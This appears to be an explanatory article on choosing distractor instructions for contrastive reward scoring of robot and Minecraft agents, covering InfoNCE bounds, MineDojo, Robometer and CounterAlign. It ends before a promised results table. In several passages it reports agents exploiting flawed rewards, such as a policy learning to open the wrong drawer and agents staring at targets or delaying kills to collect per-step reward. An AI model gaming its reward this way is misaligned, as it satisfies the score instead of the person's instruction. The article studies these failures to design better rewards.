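# Choosing distractor instructions for contrastive trajectory scoring

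## How a trajectory is scored against alternative instructions

Contrastive trajectory scoring is a way to judge whether an AI agent followed an instruction given in ordinary words. The record of the agent's attempt, called the trajectory, may be a video, a list of states and actions, or a log of tool calls. A separate model, the scorer, compares the trajectory with the instruction the agent received (the target instruction) and with a set of instructions the agent did not receive (the distractors). The better the trajectory fits the target instruction compared with the distractors, the higher the score.

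The score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts a task many times while a training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers traditionally wrote a separate reward for every task. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward for putting a bowl on a plate, which combines the distance to the target with a check that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. A scorer that takes the instruction as an input can be used for many tasks, and the survey covers 114 methods for robots that replace hand-written rewards in roughly this way.

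The policy learns whatever behavior the scorer rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. If the score is contrastive, the distractors are part of the reward, so the choice of distractors partly determines what the agent learns.

### From a score to a reward

The scorer gives trajectory $\tau$ a score $s(\tau, \ell)$ under instruction $\ell$. The simplest reward is this score alone, with no comparison to other instructions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this approach with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image of the current state and a description of the task into two vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors' directions match.

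A bare similarity is hard to read, though. Is 0.3 good? It depends on what the scorer gives to everything else, and the contrastive score builds that comparison in. With target $\ell^*$ and distractors $d_1, \dots, d_K$, it is

$$q = \frac{\exp s(\tau, \ell^*)}{\exp s(\tau, \ell^*) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp s(\tau, d_k)}$$

This formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. One can read $q$ as the probability that the trajectory follows the target instruction rather than any of the others on the list of $N = K + 1$. If all the scores are equal, $q$ is $1/N$, the chance level. Only differences between scores affect $q$, so if a sharp, well-lit video raises the score under every instruction by the same amount, $q$ stays the same.

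The obvious reward is $q$ itself. It flattens out near 1, so once the target is well ahead, a further improvement in the trajectory earns next to nothing. Another choice is $\log q$, which is just as flat at the top but falls without limit as a distractor pulls ahead, and so punishes a badly mistaken trajectory much harder. The margin over the best distractor, $s(\tau, \ell^*) - \max_k s(\tau, d_k)$, stays in the scorer's own units and never flattens, but it ignores every distractor except the strongest. These quantities are closer relatives than they look, because

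$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = s(\tau, \ell^*) - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp s(\tau, d_k)$$

and the last term always lies between the highest distractor score and that score plus $\log K$. The log-odds of $q$ are therefore a softened margin, in which a crowd of middling distractors can count for as much as one strong one.

Small changes to the reward formula can matter a great deal. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced a research platform built on Minecraft, scored trajectories with a version of CLIP tuned on YouTube footage of the game. For the instruction "shear a sheep", the distractors could include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The reward was $\max(q - 1/N, 0)$, so a trajectory received no reward unless it scored above chance. Agents trained with this reward reached 64.5 on milking a cow, with wide variation between runs, against 8.6 for agents trained on plain $q$. On hunting a cow, the figures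 were 83.5 and 0. When the task was to find a stationary object, such as a portal, rewarding $q$ at every step could produce an agent that stared at the object without approaching it. For these tasks, *MineDojo* instead rewarded the change in $q$ from one step to the next. *RL-GPT* (2024) later reused the subtraction with 31 other Minecraft tasks as distractors, which puts the chance level at 1/32.

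In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) turned $q$ into a binary reward of 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. They drew the distractors once and kept them fixed throughout training. If they had drawn a new set each time, the same behaviour could have earned 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next.

### Why compare instructions at all

The comparison rests on an idea from the study of conversation, that someone who had wanted something else would have said something else. Suppose a table holds a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and a speaker asks for "the red one". The request fits two objects, but a speaker who wanted the red square could have said "the square", which fits only one, so the red circle is the better guess. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) formalized this reasoning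 as what is now called the rational speech acts model. In the model, a speaker chooses among the words that are true of an object, with a probability inversely proportional to the number of objects each word fits. A listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the object from the word, taking into account how much each object stands out to begin with. In the paper's experiment, people bet on which object a speaker meant, and the model's predictions correlated with their bets at 0.99.

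*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended the idea from objects to sequences of actions. One of its instructions is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". Both a long route that ends at a sofa and a shorter route satisfy it. A speaker who meant the long route would more likely have said "go to the sofa", so the speaker probably meant the short one. The paper's pragmatic listener picks the action sequence that makes the instruction most probable under a model of the speaker. A policy trained to maximise $q$ has much the same objective, with $q$ in place of the speaker's probability.

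In principle, the sum in the denominator should run over everything the person might have said. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, identify this sum as the step in the reasoning that requires the most computation, and note that in many applications the set of possible utterances is infinite. Their own experiments avoid the problem by using messages of only one or two words, which name a colour, a shape or both. Nobody can list every instruction a person might give a household robot, so a finite set of distractors has to stand in for the full list. The theory does not specify which distractors to include.

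### Training the scorer and judging a trajectory

A system can use distractors at two stages, and the two uses are easy to confuse because papers tend to call the distractors "negatives" in both cases.

Distractors can serve as training examples for the scorer. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose reward model for robots, pairs a video with the instruction for a different task and sets the target progress to zero. *RoboReward* (2026) pairs videos of successful demonstrations with counterfactual instructions, so that a success at one task becomes an example of failure at another. After training, each model can judge an attempt from its video and a single instruction, without using distractors to calculate the reward.

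In this use, distractors are terms in the denominator of $q$ when a trajectory is scored. Baumli and colleagues used them this way with an off-the-shelf CLIP model whose weights they never changed, so the distractors affected only the reward.

An older system used decoys in every update of its scorer but not in its reward. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to reach goals given as images. Their scorer looked at the agent's final state and learned to distinguish the true goal from $K$ decoy images, using the same softmax as above. Their derivation suggested $\log q$ as the reward. They tried it but chose the cosine similarity between the final state and the goal, with negative values set to zero, because it stays between 0 and 1 and is less noisy, as it does not depend on which decoys are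 sampled.

Researchers also use mismatched instructions to test a scorer. *RynnValue* (2026) reports a test in which the model scores every instruction against every trajectory, and the matching pairs should score higher than the mismatched ones. They did, by a normalised margin of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the best competing model. This is evidence that the scorer can distinguish the tasks in the test, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish instructions that are more alike.

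Distractors used for scoring can only draw on differences that already affect the scorer's output. If its scores do not depend on the colour named in the instruction, no choice of distractors will make $q$ depend on it.

### A red cup and a blue cup

An invented example shows what the formula does. A robot is told to "put the red cup on the shelf". In trajectory A it does so. In trajectory B it puts the blue cup there instead, which is wrong but looks very similar, since both trajectories show an arm, a cup and a shelf. The scorer gives the target instruction 4.0 on A and 3.5 on B, so the correct trajectory scores only slightly higher. The three distractors, "close the drawer", "wipe the table" and "water the plant", have nothing to do with cups and score 0, 0.5 and 0 on both trajectories.

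For A, the target contributes $e^{4.0} \approx 54.6$ and the distractors contribute $1 + 1.65 + 1 = 3.65$, so $q = 54.6 / 58.2 \approx 0.937$. For B, the target contributes $e^{3.5} \approx 33.1$ and the distractors again contribute 3.65, so $q \approx 0.901$.

| | A: red cup on the shelf | B: blue cup on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the target | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Scores of the distractors | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
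| $q$ | 0.937 | 0.901 |
| $\log q$ | −0.065 | −0.105 |
| Margin over the best distractor | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| $\max(q - 1/N, 0)$ | 0.687 | 0.651 |

The wrong behaviour earns 96% of the reward for the right one. With a yes-or-no reward and any threshold below 0.9, it earns the full reward. With the margin, it earns 86%. The distractors don't help distinguish A from B in any of these versions, because they score the same on both. The gap between A and B in log-odds is exactly 0.5, the same as the gap in the raw scores. Adding more distractors of this kind would lower both values of $q$ without changing that gap.

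A gap of 0.036 is in principle enough for a policy to learn from, since A still scores higher, but execution errors can reverse the order. Suppose an attempt in which the arm achieves nothing scores 0 under all four instructions, so that $q$ is 0.25. A robot that goes for the red cup and fails this way in one attempt in ten then averages 0.87. If the blue cup is easier to reach and the robot never drops it, it averages 0.90 by taking the blue cup every time. Training on $q$ would therefore push it towards the blue cup.

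Something similar happens with real scorers. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) used the Robometer model to score videos of a robot arm told to open the middle of three drawers. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.679, and failed attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.619. Replacing the instruction with "pick up the cup" dropped both averages below 0.02. So the scorer separates opening a drawer from picking up a cup almost perfectly, but hardly separates one drawer from another. *CriticHack* also trained a policy on Robometer's score under the original instruction, without distractors. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and its rate of failing by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9.

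Using the other drawer as a distractor made the scoring worse when Luo and colleagues tried it on the stored videos. They subtracted the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction. The original score ranked a random successful attempt above a random wrong-drawer attempt in about 58% of pairs, while the difference between the two scores did so in only 19%. This happened because naming the top drawer raised scores to 0.747 for videos in which the *middle* drawer opened, and barely changed the others. They conclude that contrasting instructions at scoring time cannot fix this scorer, which would need training examples that show the same action on a different object. This is only one task, but RoboReward-8B, the other scorer they checked, was no better at distinguishing the drawers. The case for using a particular kind of distractor in scoring therefore also depends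 on the scorer.

### Where the distractors might come from

Proposals differ on where the alternative instructions come from. The easiest method is to draw them at random from other tasks. Other methods are to search those tasks for instructions that resemble the target, or to change only one object, direction or step in the target itself. A language model can also write the alternatives, an option that Baumli and colleagues left for future work. *TOPReward* (2026) tests a reward that needs no chosen set. The reward is based on the probability a model assigns to the whole instruction given the video, so the target is implicitly compared with everything else the model could have written.

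These views differ on two questions. The first is how the instructions in the set affect which behaviour earns the reward. Adding "put the blue cup on the shelf", for example, may change which behaviour does. The second is whether the set must exclude paraphrases. A trajectory that satisfies "put the red cup on the shelf" also satisfies "place the red cup on the shelf", and $q$ would penalise the trajectory for satisfying both.

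## The case for random distractors from other tasks

A robot dataset that covers 500 tasks already holds 499 alternatives to any one of its instructions. Drawing some of them at random requires no human labour, no other model and no theory about which mistakes the agent is likely to make. Random instructions also rarely fit the trajectory. A robot that has put a red cup on a shelf has almost certainly not watered a plant as well. Anyone who instead rewrites the target instruction, by hand or with a language model, has to check that the trajectory doesn't satisfy the new version too.

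Random distractors are easy to draw, which alone would make them a sensible default. A stronger reason to use them is that the contrastive score then gives a lower bound on how much an observer could learn about the instruction by watching the agent.

### What the score measures

Suppose instructions follow a distribution $p(\ell)$, such as the mix of requests that people send to a household robot. The agent receives a target $\ell^*$ from this distribution and produces a trajectory $\tau$. Each of the $K$ distractors comes from the same distribution, independently of the target and the trajectory. We then shuffle the $N = K + 1$ instructions and ask an observer which one the agent received.

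Before seeing the trajectory the observer can only guess, because nothing in the list sets the target apart. The observer's uncertainty is $\log N$, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Watching the trajectory reduces it. The scorer stands in for the observer, with $q$ as the probability it gives to the right answer, and the average of $-\log q$ cannot fall below the uncertainty that an ideal observer would still have. So $\log N + \mathbb{E}[\log q]$ is at most the information that the trajectory gives about the target's place in the list. And since the trajectory depends on the list only through the one instruction the agent received, it cannot reveal more about that place than about the instruction itself. Therefore

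$$\log N + \mathbb{E}[\log q] \;\le\; I(\ell^*; \tau)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between instruction and trajectory, the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever the instruction. A policy that raises the average of $\log q$ raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced $-\mathbb{E}[\log q]$ as a training loss called InfoNCE. Its appendix derives the same inequality, but one step is approximate because it replaces the distractors' total contribution with its expected value. The argument above is exact but requires the distractors to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the target.

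Because $q$ never exceeds 1, the left-hand side never exceeds $\log N$, which is 3.47 nats for 32 instructions. If an agent's behaviour perfectly identified each of 1,000 equally common instructions, the true mutual information would be 6.91 nats, but the bound from a comparison among 32 could reach only half of that. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) makes the same point about images, where the true value probably lies above the ceiling. Drawing more instructions raises the ceiling, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that the bound becomes exact as the number of draws goes to infinity. The same paper says that researchers largely credit InfoNCE's success to its estimates having much lower variance than those of rival methods.

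The value of $q$ for a single trajectory can also be interpreted. The best possible scorer is $s(\tau, \ell) = \log \frac{p(\ell \mid \tau)}{p(\ell)}$, plus any term that depends only on the trajectory. With that scorer and many distractors, $qN$ approaches the factor by which the trajectory raises the probability of the target. If $q = 1/N$, the factor is 1 and the trajectory is no evidence for the target.

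Drawing distractors independently of the target, from the same pool, also prevents a scorer from succeeding on wording alone. A scorer that ignores the video and favors natural-sounding sentences cannot beat chance on average, because the distractors sound as natural as the targets. If someone wrote the distractors to accompany the target, the same scorer might pick out the target.

In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and they propose a small modification that estimates it accurately. Their criticism applies to treating $\log N + \mathbb{E}[\log q]$ as an estimate, but the expression is still a lower bound on mutual information. The modification also brought no improvement when they used it to learn representations for other tasks, so accurate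 estimates may matter little for the practical uses of contrastive scores.

A more serious limitation of mutual information as a reward is that it doesn't measure whether the agent obeys. An agent that always fetched the blue cup when asked for the red one, and the red cup when asked for the blue one, would have the same mutual information as an obedient agent. It would get a lower reward only if the scorer matched the word "red" to red cups.

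### MineCLIP and the farm animals

*MineDojo* (2022) remains a useful test of this approach as a reward for Minecraft agents. Its scorer, MineCLIP, was trained on 640,000 short gameplay clips, each paired with its narration. The training loss was InfoNCE, so the scorer had already learned from random mismatches before any agent used it. During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP scored the agent's latest 16 frames, and the reward was the amount by which $q$ exceeded chance.

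One group of four tasks took place among cows, sheep and pigs, and acting on the wrong animal counted as failure. The table gives the mean and spread of success rates, in percent, over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The last column is for agents whose reward the developers wrote by hand, using information from inside the game.

| Task | $\max(q - 1/N, 0)$ | Plain $q$ | Hand-written reward |
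|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 62.8 ± 40.1 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 52.3 ± 33.2 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 41.9 ± 33.0 |

Subtracting the chance level helped on all four tasks, but only the result for hunting a cow is both large and stable. A spread of 37 points around 64.5 could come from, for instance, two runs that succeeded about 90% of the time and a third that succeeded about 12% of the time. On the sheep tasks, the contrastive reward did much worse than the hand-written one. The agents in the first column also received a bonus when the game registered a success, so the contrastive reward doesn't fully account for their results, although agents with only the bonus almost never succeeded (0.3% at best).

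*MineDojo* explains the large effect of subtracting a small number by saying that estimates below chance are too uncertain to reward. Another possible explanation is that plain $q$ is always positive, so the agent gets some reward at every step just for staying in the game. Training discounted future reward by 1% per step, which makes a steady 1/32 per step worth about 3.1 in total. In the sheep-hunting task, killing any animal ended the episode and stopped this reward. An agent trained on plain $q$ therefore had some reason to delay a kill, at least until it had discovered the bonus. The ablation doesn't separate the two explanations.

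Comparing the two reward formulas also doesn't show whether random distractors work better than other kinds, because the formulas differed only in how they used $q$. The scorer mattered about as much as the formula. A simpler version of MineCLIP, which averaged the frames and so lost their order, gave 6.5, 0.0, 0.6 and 0.0% on the same tasks with the subtraction.

Some of the random distractors in *MineDojo* could closely resemble the target instruction. *MineDojo* gives "hunt a sheep" as a possible distractor for "shear a sheep", which keeps the animal and changes only the action. This is a hard negative, a wrong instruction that a scorer could easily confuse with the target, and it was included only because hunting sheep was another task on the list. This will happen often when tasks come from a small world. Many of the platform's 1,581 automatically checkable goals come from templates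 that combine a target object with different equipment and terrain, so a random draw from them can easily pick one similar to the target. A pool of household chores from many different homes would supply fewer hard negatives.

*RL-GPT*, which reuses this reward, adds little evidence about the choice of distractors. It uses language models to write code for some of the agent's actions and leaves the rest to reinforcement learning. It succeeded more often than the earlier agents in the same test on selected tasks from *MineDojo*, but the agents also differ in their actions and planning.

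### Mismatched pairs as training data for a scorer

Random instructions from other tasks also serve to train scorers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model for robot arms to predict, at each frame of a video, how far the task has progressed. If the video matches the instruction, the correct answer at frame $t$ of $T$ is $t/T$. If it comes from an unrelated task, the correct answer is 0 throughout. The loss adds up the squared errors:

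$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(R(o_{1:t}, \ell) - \tfrac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, \ell)^2$$

Here $R$ is the model's prediction, $o_{1:t}$ is the matching video up to frame $t$, and $o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}$ is the unrelated one. Without the second sum, a model could do well by ignoring the instruction and predicting steady progress for any video that looks competent.

Each video in a training batch had a 20% chance of being paired with a mismatched instruction. Zhang and colleagues chose this figure in small early trials and did not tune it much. In their ablation study, they removed other ingredients one at a time, including the public robot data and the rewound videos that imitate failures, but kept the mismatched pairs in every variant. The model separated unseen tasks better than its competitors, but these experiments don't show how much of that came from the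 mismatches.

*Robometer* tests training on videos that don't match the instruction. Its model is trained to assign zero progress to a video of the wrong task, and to prefer the matching video when given both. In half of these pairs, both videos deliberately come from the same dataset. If the pairs were drawn at random across a million trajectories, the model could often detect a mismatch from the furniture or the make of robot, without using what the robot did.

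Leaving these pairs out made the model worse at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On robots and scenes outside the training data, the rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.643 to 0.560, and the average gap in reward between success and failure fell from 0.320 to 0.260. On a set of simulated tasks, the correlation fell only from 0.919 to 0.903. That drop could be noise, since there is only one figure per variant and no measure of spread. Leaving out rewound videos had a larger effect, lowering the first correlation to 0.480.

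These measures compare attempts at a single task. They show that training on mismatched instructions helps a model judge the quality of an attempt, which is a little surprising. They don't show how much it helps the model tell tasks apart, which is what the pairs are meant to teach.

A trial on a real robot arm comes closer to that purpose. The task was to put a bowl on a table, and the starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. Training on the *Robometer* reward raised this to 85%, while training on the RoboReward model's reward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object. But the two models differ in far more than their treatment of other tasks, including the amount of training data, which was about a million trajectories for Robometer and 45,000 for RoboReward.

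### A fixed set or a fresh one

A designer who draws distractors at random must still decide whether to draw them once, before training, or redraw them for every episode. Using one fixed set can bias the scores, while redrawing adds noise to them.

In this version of the red cup and blue cup example, there are 31 distractors, and every unrelated instruction scores 0 on both trajectories. The distractor "put the blue cup on the shelf" scores 3.5 on trajectory A, where the robot moves the red cup, and 4.0 on trajectory B, where it moves the blue one. The target instruction scores 4.0 on A and 3.5 on B.

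| Distractors | $q$ for A (red cup) | $q$ for B (blue cup) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 unrelated | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 30 unrelated, plus "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 0.46 | 0.28 |

If instructions this close make up 1% of the pool, 31 random draws will include none of them 73% of the time. A designer who draws the set only once will then probably train entirely under the case in the first row, where no episode includes a distractor about the other cup. More training doesn't correct this.

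With a fresh draw for every episode, about a quarter of the episodes include a close instruction, and the wrong cup loses more on average. But B earns 0.52 under a lucky draw while A earns 0.46 under an unlucky one, so the training algorithm will sometimes reinforce the wrong attempt only because of the draw. This error averages out over many attempts, but training takes longer. It is worst for a yes-or-no reward like that of Baumli and colleagues, who kept their distractor set fixed. Warde-Farley and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the random decoys out of the reward.

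A designer can get most of both benefits by drawing a fresh set of distractors for each round of training and using it for every attempt at the same instruction in that round. The algorithm then compares A and B within one row of the table, where A always wins, and the rare close instructions still appear over many rounds.

The information bound above assumes fresh draws of distractors. It also holds for a fixed list of $N$ instructions if each is equally likely to be the target and the other $N - 1$ always serve as distractors, though it then applies only to instructions on that list. The ceiling of $\log N$ is not a limitation in this case, because $\log N$ is the total information needed to identify which instruction the agent received. Training on a whole list of Minecraft tasks, with each scored against the rest, comes close to this case.

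### Are random distractors too easy?

The main objection to random distractors is that any half-competent scorer can reject them, so the agent learns nothing from them once it attempts roughly the right task. Results from *Robometer* support this. Given two videos and an instruction, the model picked the video of the right task 97.6% of the time. When both videos showed the right task but differed in quality, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time. Yet in experiments by Luo and colleagues, the same model could hardly distinguish the middle drawer from the top one.

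The information bound has the same weakness. Suppose there are 100 equally common instructions, including one for the red cup and one for the blue cup. An agent carries out 99 of them perfectly but always brings the blue cup when asked for the red one. It fails 1% of requests, and the mutual information falls by 0.3%, from 4.605 nats to 4.591.

A defender of random draws can accept that figure without seeing it as a fault. If the pool mirrors what people ask for, a distinction that matters in 2% of requests should have little effect on the score, and a hand-picked set full of cups would exaggerate its importance. This is a fair answer if the goal is good average behaviour across the pool, but it is a poor answer for someone who asked for the red cup, because the reward should measure how well the trajectory follows that particular instruction.

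The other reply is to draw more distractors. If a share $p$ of the pool is close to the target, the chance that $K$ draws include at least one close instruction is $1 - (1 - p)^K$.

| Share of close instructions | Chance of at least one in 31 draws | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 27% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 693 | 2,995 |

If 1% of random distractors are close, a designer needs about 300 to be fairly sure of getting at least one close distractor. The compute this takes depends on the scorer. MineCLIP encodes text and video separately, so each instruction needs encoding only once and an extra distractor adds almost no compute. The *Robometer* model, with four billion parameters, processes the instruction and the video together, so scoring one trajectory against its own instruction and 299 distractors would take 300 passes.

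Large sets also dilute the effect of any close instructions they include. In the cup example, A leads B by 0.5 in log-odds if all the distractors are unrelated. With "put the blue cup on the shelf" as the only distractor, the lead doubles to 1.0. Adding 30 unrelated instructions to that one reduces the lead to 0.79, and adding 298 reduces it to 0.56, which removes nearly all of the benefit. The dilution would be weaker with a scorer that gave unrelated instructions much lower scores.

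The margin over the best distractor stays at 1.0 however many unrelated instructions are added, because it depends only on the strongest distractor. But the strongest may be a paraphrase of the target, and larger sets make that more likely. If one instruction in a thousand is a paraphrase, 299 draws will include at least one 26% of the time, compared with 3% for 31 draws. The claim that random distractors are rarely true of the trajectory therefore holds for small sets but weakens as the sets grow.

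Using a pool with more instructions close to the target takes less computation than drawing more distractors. A 95% chance of drawing at least one close instruction takes 299 draws if one in a hundred is close, but only 29 if one in ten is. Restricting the draw to tasks from the same kitchen or the same dataset, as *Robometer* does for half of its training pairs, raises the share of close instructions without anyone having to identify them. Selecting instructions for their similarity to the target raises it further, but the information bound then no longer applies because the distractors are not independent of the target.

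## The case for similar instructions mined from other tasks

A designer who wants close distractors can search the task set for similar instructions, which researchers call mining. For "open the middle drawer", the search would return "open the top drawer" and "close the middle drawer", if other tasks use those instructions, and would rarely return "water the plant". Advocates of mining value it because the instructions are real. Someone wrote "open the top drawer" for a task that the robot has to perform, so the difference between the drawers matters to somebody. The dataset also contains demonstrations of both tasks, so a designer can check whether the scorer detects the difference.

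Mining gives up the information bound that random draws provide, but a related bound survives in a simple case. Suppose the task set falls into groups of similar instructions, and every distractor comes from the target's own group, drawn independently from the same distribution as the target within that group. Writing $G$ for the group,

$$\log N + \mathbb{E}[\log q] \;\le\; I(\ell^*; \tau \mid G)$$

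The right-hand side is the information the trajectory gives about the instruction to an observer who already knows the group. Over a pool of 100 instructions, an agent that brought the blue cup when asked for the red one lost only 0.3% of the information. Within a group of only the two cup instructions, it loses all of it, because it brings the blue cup under both. Real tasks don't fall into neat groups by similarity, so for most mined sets the inequality is only a guide.

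### From a list of instructions to a band

Mining comes from text retrieval, where a model learns to match a search query to the right document, and where wrong documents that resemble the right one make useful training examples. For instructions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert every instruction in the task set into a vector, called an embedding, with a model that places similar texts near one another.
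2. Rank the instructions by their similarity to the target.
3. Drop those above an upper limit, which may be paraphrases, and those below a lower limit, which are as easy as random draws. The rest form the band.
4. Drop any instruction that makes no sense in the scene. If the table holds no blue cup, a good scorer can reject "put the blue cup on the shelf" whatever the robot does.

Experiments on images support dropping both the easiest and the very hardest distractors. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) studied models that learn by telling one image from many others. The easiest 95% or so of the wrong images were unnecessary when training included the hardest 5%, and were not enough on their own. The very hardest were harmful, which the paper attributes to images of the same class as the one being identified.

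Retrieval researchers set the upper limit in several ways. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which trains models to find document pages, uses the most similar wrong pages that score below 95% of the right page's score. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tuned three kinds of limit, and the best values were a similarity of 0.6, 0.15 below the right document's score, and 90% of that score. *SAIL-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) argues that a single limit for all datasets is often a poor choice, so for each dataset it picks the limit that best separates known matches from known mismatches. *RzenEmbed* (2025) instead drops a wrong document if it is too similar to the right one.

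In trajectory scoring, the trajectory replaces the query and the target instruction replaces the right document. A 95% rule then drops any distractor that scores above 95% of the target's score on the same trajectory, so the result depends on which trajectory is used. In the cup example, "put the blue cup on the shelf" scores 3.5 on the correct trajectory A, 88% of the target's 4.0, and stays in the set. On trajectory B, where the robot took the blue cup, it reaches 114% and would drop out when it is needed. A designer who mines distractors for a reward should therefore compute the band from demonstrations or from the instructions themselves, never from the attempt being scored.

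The top-ranked candidates also change little from one episode to the next, so the same few distractors recur. *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) draws a random subset of the top candidates to keep its model from overfitting to common ones. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) replaces a hard negative during training once its score has fallen well below its starting value, because an example may become easier as the model learns. Replacing distractors this way matters only if the scorer is still being trained.

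### Similar in wording, scene or behaviour

Ranking by text embeddings finds instructions with similar wording, which may describe quite different tasks. Embeddings often handle opposites and word order badly, as Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. The alternatives are to compare the camera images from when the robot received each instruction, or the robot's movements.

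The table gives invented similarities to the target instruction "put the red cup on the shelf" for a trajectory that starts with a red cup and a blue cup on a table.

| Candidate | Wording | Scene | Behaviour | Scene × behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take the red cup off the shelf" | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "wipe the table", in the same kitchen | 0.30 | **0.98** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "store the jar in the cupboard", in another kitchen | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.97** | 0.39 |
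| "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | **0.86** |

Ranking instructions by similarity of wording selects one that the robot couldn't carry out, because the red cup isn't on the shelf yet. Ranking by similarity of scene selects wiping the table, which any decent scorer can tell from moving a cup. Ranking by similarity of behaviour selects the instruction about the jar, whose demonstration shows almost the same arm movement, but there is no jar in view. Multiplying the scene and behaviour similarities selects the instruction about the blue cup, which describes the mistake the robot is likely to make.

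An upper limit on similarity in wording can also admit or exclude the wrong instructions. A paraphrase such as "stand the crimson mug on the ledge" shares few words with the target and might fall below the limit, while "take the red cup off the shelf" might exceed it and be excluded.

### CounterAlign

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) mines instructions by scene and behaviour to train a reward for robots, starting from successful demonstrations only. Behaviour cloning, the usual way to use such data, trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions and never shows it a wrong one. CounterAlign makes wrong examples by pairing a short stretch of a demonstration, called an action chunk, with an instruction from another task.

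For an observation $o$ and action chunk $a$, the closeness of another instruction $\ell'$ is

$$S(o, a, \ell') = \max_{(o', a') \text{ under } \ell'} S_o(o, o') \cdot S_a(a, a')$$

Here $S_o$ is the cosine similarity of the image features, and $S_a$ is the product of the cosine similarities of the actions at each step. The maximum runs over every moment in the demonstrations of $\ell'$. An instruction is therefore close, regardless of its wording, if at some point while following it the robot was in a similar-looking scene and moved in a similar way. CounterAlign uses $\ell'$ as a wrong instruction only if $S$ lies between two thresholds, whose values Kondoh and colleagues don't report.

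Using the observation excludes instructions from scenes that look nothing like the current one, and it makes the choice depend on the moment. While the arm is rising from its resting position, its movement may suit the red cup and the blue cup equally well, so $S$ exceeds the upper threshold and the pair doesn't count as wrong. Once the arm turns towards one cup, $S$ for the other cup's instruction can fall into the band.

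Multiplying the step similarities makes $S_a$ strict: ten steps that each match at 0.95 give only 0.60. As written, the formula also gives a similarity of 1 when every action in a chunk with an even number of steps points exactly the opposite way, because the minus signs cancel. Exact opposites are probably rare in robot data, but anyone who reuses the formula should rule them out.

CounterAlign uses the mined pairs to train a discriminator, which outputs the probability $D_{\text{rel}}$ that an action chunk follows an instruction in the observed scene. The original demonstrations are the correct examples. Incorrect examples replace either the instruction or the action chunk with one from a similarity band, which is set separately for instructions and action chunks. If both are replaced, the new action may follow the new instruction, so CounterAlign leaves those pairs unlabelled and uses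 a training method that allows for some of them being correct.

Left to itself, the discriminator overfits and its outputs saturate near 0 and 1. The reward contains $\log D_{\text{rel}}$, which then barely distinguishes a good action from a slightly better one. CounterAlign counters this with an entropy term, which lowers the loss in proportion to

$$H(D) = -D \log D - (1 - D)\log(1 - D)$$

Entropy is greatest at $D = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1, so the entropy term penalizes certainty. If the ordinary loss on a matching pair is $-\log D$ and the entropy term has a coefficient of 0.5, the total loss is lowest at $D \approx 0.90$ instead of 1.

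A second discriminator, $D_{\text{adv}}$, learns to tell the demonstrators' actions from the policy's own. The reward is a weighted sum of the two logarithms:

$$r = (1 - w)\log D_{\text{adv}} + w \log D_{\text{rel}}$$

CounterAlign needs no distractors once training is over, because their influence is already in $D_{\text{rel}}$. The policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without new attempts. A critic, a model that estimates future reward, gives more weight to the better demonstrated actions. CounterAlign also treats instructions above the upper threshold as near-matches and adds them to the critic's training data.

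Kondoh and colleagues applied this to π0.5, an existing robot policy, and tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that deliberately differ from the training data. The table shows success rates averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. From the third row on, each row adds one component to the row above.

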